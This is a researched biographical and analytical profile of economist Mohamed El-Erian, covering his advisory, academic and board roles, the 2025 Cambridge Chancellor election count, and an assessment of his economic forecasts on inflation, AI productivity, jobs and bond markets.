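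The Council's final memo, later that year, assessed progress candidly, according to the Center for Global Development's *The President's Global Development Council's Last Hurrah* (2016). The reviewer regretted that the memo had nothing on global health, which took almost a third of US aid money, and doubted whether the administration had taken the Council seriously. El-Erian's time as chair ended in January 2017. A former member told Igoe that more than half of the members had resigned by 1 February (*More than half of President Trump's Global Development Council have resigned*, 2017). One of those who resigned objected to Trump's policies on abortion and refugees.

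### Adviser to Allianz

When El-Erian resigned from PIMCO, its owner, Allianz, kept him on to advise its board of management on the world economy and government policy. Allianz (2014) announced that he would report directly to its chief executive, Michael Diekmann. Flanagan (2014) reports in *El-Erian Joins Allianz as Chief Economic Advisor* that Diekmann later said the post was part-time.

El-Erian's job as chief economic adviser at Allianz is very different from running PIMCO. He can tell the board what he expects from interest rates or a trade dispute, but the board decides how to respond. No published return depends on his advice alone, so outsiders cannot judge it as they could judge his emerging-market fund. He has held the post for more than twelve years, longer than any other job except his time at the IMF, which suggests that Allianz values his advice.

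### President of Queens'

On 1 October 2020, El-Erian became the 42nd president of Queens' College, Cambridge, where he had studied. The college elected him to succeed Lord Eatwell, who had held the post for 23 years. Cambridge's colleges are self-governing and admit, house and tutor students, while the university runs lectures and examinations and awards degrees. Queens' has about 1,300 students, staff and Fellows (senior academics who belong to the college).

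The president of Queens' has less power than the title suggests. According to *Appointment of President* (2024), the job description for El-Erian's successor, the president and some 60 Fellows form the Governing Body, which has overall responsibility for the college and normally meets ten times a year. The Senior Tutor runs academic affairs from day to day, and the Senior Bursar runs everything else. The president chairs the Governing Body and the main committees, helps to choose new Fellows, represents Queens' in the university and spends much time with alumni and donors. A president used to running a company therefore has to get things done mostly by winning the Fellows' agreement.

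The college allows its president to keep some outside work. It expects the president to be in Cambridge for a substantial part of each term but is more flexible in the vacations. El-Erian could therefore remain at Allianz, teach in Philadelphia and sit on company boards while president.

Queens' College installed El-Erian as president in its chapel on 30 September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only a few students and Fellows attended, and the rest of the college could watch online (Queens' College's *Installation of the President*). When he was elected, he had promised to broaden access, increase diversity and support research (Queens' College's *Dr Mohamed A. El-Erian elected as new President*).

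In November 2024 the college reported success in raising money for new master's and doctoral scholarships for students who could not otherwise afford to continue. It also paid extra bursaries to undergraduates from poorer families, and planned to refurbish its buildings and cut their carbon emissions, with major projects at Owlstone Croft and Grange Road. Queens' praised El-Erian's "astute leadership" in the same document, but a college looking for a new president is unlikely to criticise the outgoing one. Some of this work must have begun under Eatwell, and the bursar, the tutors and the fundraising staff did much of it.

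When Queens' elected El-Erian, he was already co-chairing "Dear World, Yours Cambridge", a fundraising campaign for the whole university and all its colleges. That campaign almost certainly raised the £2.2 billion that the press has attributed to Queens' under his leadership.

In 2015 El-Erian also proposed, and helped to pay for, an institute at Cambridge for behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make decisions rather than how a perfectly rational person would. The El-Erian Institute of Behavioural Economics and Policy opened in 2022 at the university's business school, Cambridge Judge. Its academic director, Lucia Reisch, is also the first El-Erian Professor, according to Queens' College. El-Erian founded the institute, but the credit for its research belongs to Reisch and her colleagues.

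El-Erian left the presidency of Queens' on 30 September 2025, after five years. The college offered his successor a term of ten years, or fewer if its retirement rules required it. El-Erian turned 67 in 2025, so those rules may explain his shorter term. Dame Menna Rawlings, a former British ambassador to France, succeeded him on 1 October. The Cambridge University Reporter's *College Notices* (2025) had recorded her election in June.

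### The election for Chancellor

In his last months at Queens', El-Erian stood for Chancellor of the University of Cambridge. According to the university, the Chancellor has no executive responsibilities but advises its leaders in private, helps with fundraising and speaks for it in public. The Vice-Chancellor runs the university. The new Chancellor would serve for ten years rather than for life, as previous ones had.

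El-Erian's experience suited the post, since he had raised money for the university and knew many people in business and government abroad. His supporters included Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, and the broadcaster Emily Maitlis, both of whom had studied at Queens'. The journalist Adam Boulton thought the only serious candidates were El-Erian and Lord Browne, a former head of the oil company BP, but endorsed Browne.

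Ten people stood for election. The university's academic staff and its graduates with more than a bachelor's degree could vote. Most older graduates qualified because Cambridge lets them convert a BA to an MA without further study. Online voting was available for the first time, and more than 23,000 people used it, while almost 2,000 voted in person.

Voters ranked as many candidates as they liked. If nobody had more than half of the votes, the officials eliminated the last-placed candidate and passed each of those votes to the voter's next choice still in the race. A vote with no further choice dropped out. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices* (2025) give every stage of the count:

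| | First count | Sixth count | Seventh count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Smith | 4,500 | 6,137 | 8,003 | 10,569 |
| Mohamed El-Erian | 4,818 | 6,246 | 7,284 | 8,440 |
| Sandi Toksvig | 4,114 | 6,069 | 6,566 | – |
| Lord Browne | 3,526 | 4,503 | – | – |
| Six other candidates | 8,096 | – | – | – |
| No further choice | – | 2,099 | 3,201 | 6,045 |

El-Erian led through the first six counts, although Toksvig, a broadcaster and comedian, came within 19 votes of him at the fifth. He lost the lead when Browne was eliminated. Lord Smith, a former Labour culture secretary and the head of Pembroke College, received 1,866 of Browne's votes, and El-Erian received 1,038.

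Toksvig's supporters did more than Browne's to help Smith beat El-Erian. Browne's supporters appeared to have helped swing the result, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Labour minister Chris Smith elected Cambridge chancellor*, and their votes did put Smith ahead. But when Toksvig was eliminated, 2,566 of her votes passed to Smith and only 1,156 to El-Erian, which added 1,410 to Smith's lead. If Browne's votes had split evenly between the two men, El-Erian would have stayed 109 votes ahead until Toksvig's elimination and still lost by about 1,300.

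Smith won by 55.6% to 44.4% of the 19,009 votes remaining in the final round. Of all 25,054 valid votes, he had 42% and El-Erian 34%. El-Erian had the most first-choice votes, with 19%, but Smith gained more from later choices. Of the 15,736 people who put neither of them first, 6,069 ended up with Smith and 3,622 with El-Erian.

### Wharton and company boards

El-Erian has been a part-time professor at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, since July 2019. He is a professor of practice, a post that universities use to bring in people with professional experience. He is also a Senior Global Fellow at the university's Lauder Institute, which combines business degrees with international studies. He contributes to the curriculum and mentors students there, according to the institute.

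He held several commercial posts alongside his academic ones, and most continued after he left Queens'. In the list below, his positions in 2026 come from GIC's *Dr Mohamed El-Erian*, and the dates of his company directorships come from Fintool, a financial data service.

| Organisation | El-Erian's role | Connection with markets |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Chief economic adviser since 2014 | Insurer that invests heavily in bonds and owns PIMCO |
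| Gramercy | Chair, since 2020 or earlier | Manages investments in emerging markets |
| GIC | Adviser, April 2017 to March 2026 | Invests Singapore's foreign reserves around the world |
| Barclays | Director, January 2020 to September 2024 | Bank whose profits depend partly on interest rates |
| Under Armour | Director since October 2018, chair since April 2024 | Sportswear maker affected by tariffs and consumer spending |

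He also serves on the board of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation with no investment business.

His work for Gramercy and Allianz overlaps most with the subjects he discusses in public. If he argues that the US Federal Reserve should cut interest rates and it does, bond prices will usually rise. Gramercy's funds may benefit too, because lower American rates tend to send money into emerging markets. Under Armour has a narrower interest, in tariffs, because it imports much of what it sells.

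These posts keep him in regular contact with people who invest large sums, which is part of what makes his views worth reading. But an organisation's chair or adviser may be slower to criticise it, or to argue publicly for a policy that would hurt it, and readers would not know if he left something out. None of this shows that he has shaped an opinion to suit an employer.

Readers can allow for this only if they know about the posts. In November 2026 a German news report, *Experte sieht nach Huang-Rückkehr Wandel der Wirtschaftsordnung* (2026), introduced El-Erian as a capital-markets expert and Allianz adviser when he commented on Jensen Huang's return as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The description was accurate but omitted that he also chairs an emerging-market fund manager.

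## Books and columns, from the New Normal to artificial intelligence

El-Erian wrote for newspapers while he ran PIMCO, and commentary became a larger part of his work after he left. Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers around the world, has carried his columns since his PIMCO years. He became a Bloomberg columnist in 2014 and is also a contributing editor of the Financial Times.

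Biographies differ on which of these arrangements still hold. His entry in Noema, a magazine that has published him, lists weekly Bloomberg columns, a monthly one for Project Syndicate and the Financial Times post, but still describes him as president of Queens'. A later entry by Oninvest mentions no columns. His recent output is better evidence. Project Syndicate distributed a column of his in September 2026, and the Financial Times published one on 30 November. His weekly Substack letter, *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets* (2026), has more than 32,000 subscribers and was still appearing in late October. The Bloomberg column may have ended, since only the older biography lists it.

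He has also written or co-written three books. *When Markets Collide* (2008) argued that economic power was shifting towards emerging markets faster than investors and institutions were adjusting, and it won the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs prize for the year's best business book. *The Only Game in Town* (2016) dealt with central banks. He wrote *Permacrisis* (2023) with the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, the Nobel prize-winning economist Michael Spence and Reid Lidow. They proposed new approaches to growth, economic management and international cooperation.

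### The New Normal

In May 2009, El-Erian published an essay setting out PIMCO's forecast for the next three to five years, which he called the New Normal. Others had used the phrase before, but he used it to predict specifically that growth in the advanced economies would stay subdued and unemployment high, that governments would intervene more, and that finance would lose its leading position.

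He expected three changes to hold growth back. Households and banks that had borrowed too much would pay down their debts instead of spending and lending. Governments would regulate finance more tightly, and cross-border trade and investment would meet more political resistance. In his Per Jacobsson Lecture in Washington in October 2010, he complained that officials in rich countries were treating a structural problem as an ordinary downturn.

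Many economists did expect an ordinary recovery. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, predicted a V-shaped one in 2009, relying on an earlier finding by Victor Zarnowitz that deep American recessions usually led to fast recoveries. The White House was also optimistic in Obama's first budget:

| US growth | White House forecast, February 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
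| 2011 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The White House expected the economy to grow by 12% over the three years, but it grew by less than 7%. US growth averaged about 2.4% a year in the 2010s, compared with roughly 3% in the two decades before the crisis. Unemployment didn't fall below 5% until 2016. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero until December 2015 and never raised it above 2.5% that decade.

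Other parts of the forecast were wrong. El-Erian had warned that the risks would shift over time towards higher inflation expectations and stagflation (rising prices with weak growth), but US inflation was below the Fed's 2% target for most of the 2010s. PIMCO also expected low investment returns, but American shares returned more than 13% a year over the decade. An investor who avoided shares because of the economic forecast would have missed large gains.

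El-Erian was right that growth would be slow, but economists still disagree about the reason. In their history of financial crises, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff found that economies usually recover slowly from banking crises, which supports his explanation. Lawrence Summers argued in 2013 that demand had been too weak since before the crash. John Fernald, Robert Hall, James Stock and Mark Watson departed further from El-Erian's explanation in 2017. After allowing for the recession, they traced almost all of the shortfall to slow productivity growth and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work. Both trends had begun before 2008. American households had also cut their debts substantially by the mid-2010s, but growth did not speed up much afterwards, which suggests that debt was not the main cause of the slow growth.

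### The T-junction

In *The Only Game in Town*, El-Erian argued that central banks had prevented a depression and then had to keep supporting the economy because politicians did too little. Central banks could hold down interest rates and buy bonds, but they could not reform taxes, build infrastructure or write off a country's excessive debts. Low interest rates and bond purchases raised share and property prices, which made owners richer and encouraged financial risk-taking, while companies remained slow to invest in new capacity.

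He thought this could not last and that the economy was approaching a "T-junction", where the existing road would end, probably within three years. One turning led to lower growth, recessions and financial instability. The other led to faster growth that more people would share, if governments reformed their economies, supported demand, reduced the worst debts and cooperated internationally.

The three years ended early in 2019. By then, the Fed had raised interest rates eight times since the book's publication, and US growth had reached about 3% in 2018, helped by tax cuts. That looked a little like the better road. But the Fed cut rates three times later in 2019, and the European Central Bank resumed its bond purchases that November. Growth was still moderate, inflation low and central banks indispensable, so the old road had not ended within the three years. That changed with the pandemic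 in 2020, when governments spent on a huge scale, and the inflation that followed brought near-zero interest rates to an end.

El-Erian's warning about political anger proved more accurate, since Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in the year the book came out. But his T-junction forecast for the economy could hardly be wrong except on timing, because either a boom or a slump would have fitted it. Only continued moderate growth could count against it, and growth did stay moderate until the pandemic.

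### Inflation

El-Erian's criticism of the Fed in 2021 was much easier to test. US consumer prices began to rise quickly that spring as the economy reopened, and the Fed called the increase "transitory". In August its chair, Jerome Powell, pointed out that a few goods, such as used cars, accounted for much of it. El-Erian replied in columns and interviews that shortages would last longer than the Fed thought, and that companies were already passing on higher costs and workers were already seeking higher pay. He wanted the Fed to start reducing its bond purchases, then $120 billion a month. In December he told CBS that "transitory" was probably the worst inflation call in the Fed's history.

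Inflation was 6.8% when he said so and peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The Fed, which had dropped the word only in November 2021, began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had them above 5% by mid-2023. El-Erian was right that inflation would persist, although he was not the first to worry. Summers and Olivier Blanchard, another former chief economist of the IMF, had warned in February 2021 that government spending could overheat the economy. Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, later found that energy, food and shortages had caused most of the early surge, and that the tight labour market mattered more over time. The Fed therefore had a reasonable explanation for how inflation started, but took too long to revise its view of how it would continue.

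El-Erian also expected the delay to do lasting damage. In October 2022 he told CBS that there was a very high risk of a damaging recession, which the Fed could have avoided by acting earlier. No recession followed, and the US economy grew by 2.9% in 2023. Unemployment stayed below 4% and inflation fell to 3.4% by the end of the year.

In an April 2024 column, *Navigating Major Transitions in an Uncertain Economy*, he noted that the economy had done better than forecasters expected in 2023, and warned that the surprise in 2024 could be much less favourable. The IMF was then forecasting US growth of 2.7% for the year, and actual growth was 2.8%. The less favourable surprise did not happen, but he had written only that it "could", so the column was more a warning than a wrong forecast. His 2022 recession call was more definite and is fairer to weigh against his success with inflation.

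### AI and productivity

In *Mohamed El-Erian finds that while diffusion of AI has been very broad*, his Project Syndicate column of September 2026, El-Erian said he was excited about AI. He reasoned that intelligence goes into almost everything people produce, so making it cheaper and more plentiful could raise output across the economy. He quoted James Manyika, his former vice-chair on the Global Development Council and now at Google, who calls AI an "invention machine for inventions". On that view, AI would speed up both people's existing work and the research that leads to new products.

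El-Erian thinks the main obstacle is adoption. He has long distinguished working "on" AI (building models and data centres) from working "with" it (using the models in ordinary jobs). At the start of 2026 he wrote in *Mohamed El-Erian thinks that last year's economic tailwinds will give way …* that the West was falling behind China and parts of the Middle East in working with AI. In September he cited a Google study that found many organisations had adopted AI but few had built it deeply into their work. Google sells AI and would gain from deeper adoption, though the finding could still be right.

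The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects far less. He projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, as AI Frontiers reports in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. He arrived at that figure in 2024 by multiplying the share of work that AI would affect profitably within the decade by the average cost saving on that work:

0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071.

So AI would change less than 5% of the economy's work and make that part about 15% cheaper. Acemoglu based the cost savings on experiments with 2023 chatbots. Later models can do more kinds of work, which would raise the share of work affected and perhaps the savings. His estimate also leaves out any gain from faster invention. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia gets annual growth as high as 18% in scenarios that include much wider automation.

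El-Erian does not mention Acemoglu's estimate in the September column. Manyika's point about invention is a partial answer to it, and so is the argument that companies have barely begun to use what AI can already do. But El-Erian gives no figure for productivity and no date by which the gains should appear, so nobody will be able to check this forecast as they can his view of inflation.

### AI and jobs

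El-Erian expects growth to create fewer jobs than it used to. In *Mohamed El-Erian argues that the US economy is locked in …*, a December 2025 column, he called this the "decoupling" of employment from GDP and made it part of his central forecast for 2026. He worried that growth without hiring would widen the gap between rich and poor. A few weeks later he pointed out that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025 while job creation was weak.

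He added that the decoupling had begun even though companies were only starting to adopt AI, which makes AI unlikely to be the main cause so far. Other evidence supports this. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). The following month Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford found no sign of job destruction across the whole economy, although he thought AI would probably affect entry-level jobs (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). Lower immigration could also slow hiring without slowing growth much.

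The economist Dean Baker argues that fast productivity growth need not eliminate jobs. US productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, he writes in *On the Money* (2026), and most Americans' wages rose because laws and institutions spread the gains. He also doubts that AI will produce such a boom. Baker was responding to Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and El-Erian might accept much of his historical account. In November 2025, El-Erian urged companies to use AI to improve the quality of their workers' labour as well as to replace it, according to Asianet Newsable's *El-Erian Warns Failure To Work 'With' AI Risks Fueling Political, Social Opposition*.

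### Paying for the boom

That same month, El-Erian warned that the AI bubble would "end in tears" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will 'end in tears'*). In 2026 he spoke of a "rational bubble". DT Next's *AI is a bubble. Maybe that's OK* credits the phrase to Michael Spence and defines it as a bubble that could hurt investors when it bursts but leave the economy fundamentally better off. The two judgments are compatible because a technology can stay useful after many of its investors have lost money, as happened with railways and fibre-optic cables.

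By the summer of 2026 he was more concerned about how the boom affected other borrowers. The largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, were selling huge amounts of bonds while governments ran large deficits. China was buying fewer US government bonds for geopolitical reasons, and Japan and the Gulf states had problems at home. With more bonds for sale and fewer reliable buyers, sellers had to offer higher yields, which also raised mortgage rates. He made this argument in an article for The New York Times on 20 August, which Gramercy, the investment firm he chairs, publicised. Data centres also pushed up electricity prices in some parts of the United States.

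He told CNBC in early September that this imbalance explained the rise in yields much better than inflation or doubts about the Fed did (Ya Libnan, *Global bond sell-off likely not over yet*, 2026). In October he said that tighter money would hurt housing and consumer credit more than the big technology companies (EconoTimes, *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures*, 2026). If so, people who want to buy a house bear some of the cost of the AI boom.

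His 2026 market forecasts had mixed results. The July forecasts come from CNBC's *There's no way this bond market can fund the markets' needs* (2026), and the figures for the end of November come from *安联首席经济顾问警告2027年四大市场风险* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

| When | What El-Erian expected | What had happened by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Enthusiasm for AI would lose force as investors became choosier | Shares went on to record highs; the Nasdaq 100 index later fell 14% from its peak |
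| July | Bond yields would have to rise | They reached their highest in decades by early September |
| July | The Fed would leave interest rates unchanged for the rest of the year | Traders saw a 96% chance of a quarter-point rise in December and a 4% chance of a larger one |
| September | The sell-off in government bonds would continue | The bond market had steadied |

His error about the Fed also weakens his explanation of the bond market. Recent high inflation figures had convinced traders that the Fed would keep raising rates, so inflation probably affected yields more than he had allowed.

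### What he fears in 2027

El-Erian set out his latest view in a Financial Times column, which the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan translated as *الأسواق تهدد بلي ذراع صناع السياسات والشركات* (2026). He acknowledged that markets had financed AI through most of 2026 without breaking. But some of that resilience was "borrowed", he wrote, because governments and companies had taken on more debt and run down their stocks of energy. AI companies were also increasingly financing one another. For example, a chipmaker may invest in a customer that then buys its chips. The chipmaker counts the sale as revenue even though it supplied some of the money, and trouble at one company can spread to the other.

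He now thinks a financial or technical accident in AI could hurt share prices and business investment enough to make a recession more likely. He also thinks the industry has failed to win enough public support, as the opposition to data centres shows, and that people may lose patience before the productivity gains arrive. He thought a good and a bad 2027 were about equally likely and said the outcome depended on policymakers and companies, much as he had with the T-junction. A year earlier he had given a middle course up to a 50% chance and thought a boom and a crisis were about equally likely.

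El-Erian's hopes for AI have changed little since 2025, but his worries have shifted from overpriced shares and slow adoption to debt, electricity bills and politics. In September he called the longer-term danger of "extinction" obviously important, but said the immediate side effects concerned him more.

### Governments, companies and Nvidia

In 2025 El-Erian asked governments to agree basic standards and regulations for AI, and asked the leading AI companies to do more to stop criminals and other hostile users from turning it into a weapon. By September 2026 he was calling for partnerships between governments and companies that could adapt quickly. His example was Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Hassabis had backed El-Erian for Chancellor of Cambridge.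 An AI version of the authority could hire specialists more easily than a ministry, but it would need to be independent of the companies it regulated, and El-Erian did not explain how to achieve this.

He has been less consistent about how far governments should direct business. In July 2026 he wrote a New York Times essay on the economic statecraft of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, headlined "America Was Being Played. The Bessent Doctrine Says Those Days Are Over." Lester (2026), in *Thinking About the Trump Administration's "Doctrine of Economic Statecraft"*, suspected that such views partly reflected the latest fashion in Washington. Meyerson (2026), in *Can American Economics Change?*, welcomed El-Erian's argument that economics should now put the national interest first, but thought it did not go nearly far enough. Two months later El-Erian criticised Bessent's Treasury for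 buying more long-term government bonds to hold down yields. He told CNBC that the Treasury seemed to believe it could impose outcomes on markets as well as influence them, which he called "a step too far". He added that it could not move so large a market for long without unintended damage.

Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports about his private relationships, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. Trump told CNBC that he had talked to the board and persuaded it to bring Huang back, according to iefimerida's *Η επιστροφή του Τζένσεν Χουάνγκ στην Nvidia δείχνει ότι η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). *Experte sieht nach Huang-Rückkehr Wandel der Wirtschaftsordnung* reports that El-Erian saw this as a change in the economic order. A week later, he wrote in the Financial Times that Nvidia's troubles had shaken the whole market because investors regard the company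 as the "central bank" of the AI industry. It supplies many other companies with capital, loans and credit for their purchases, he explained.
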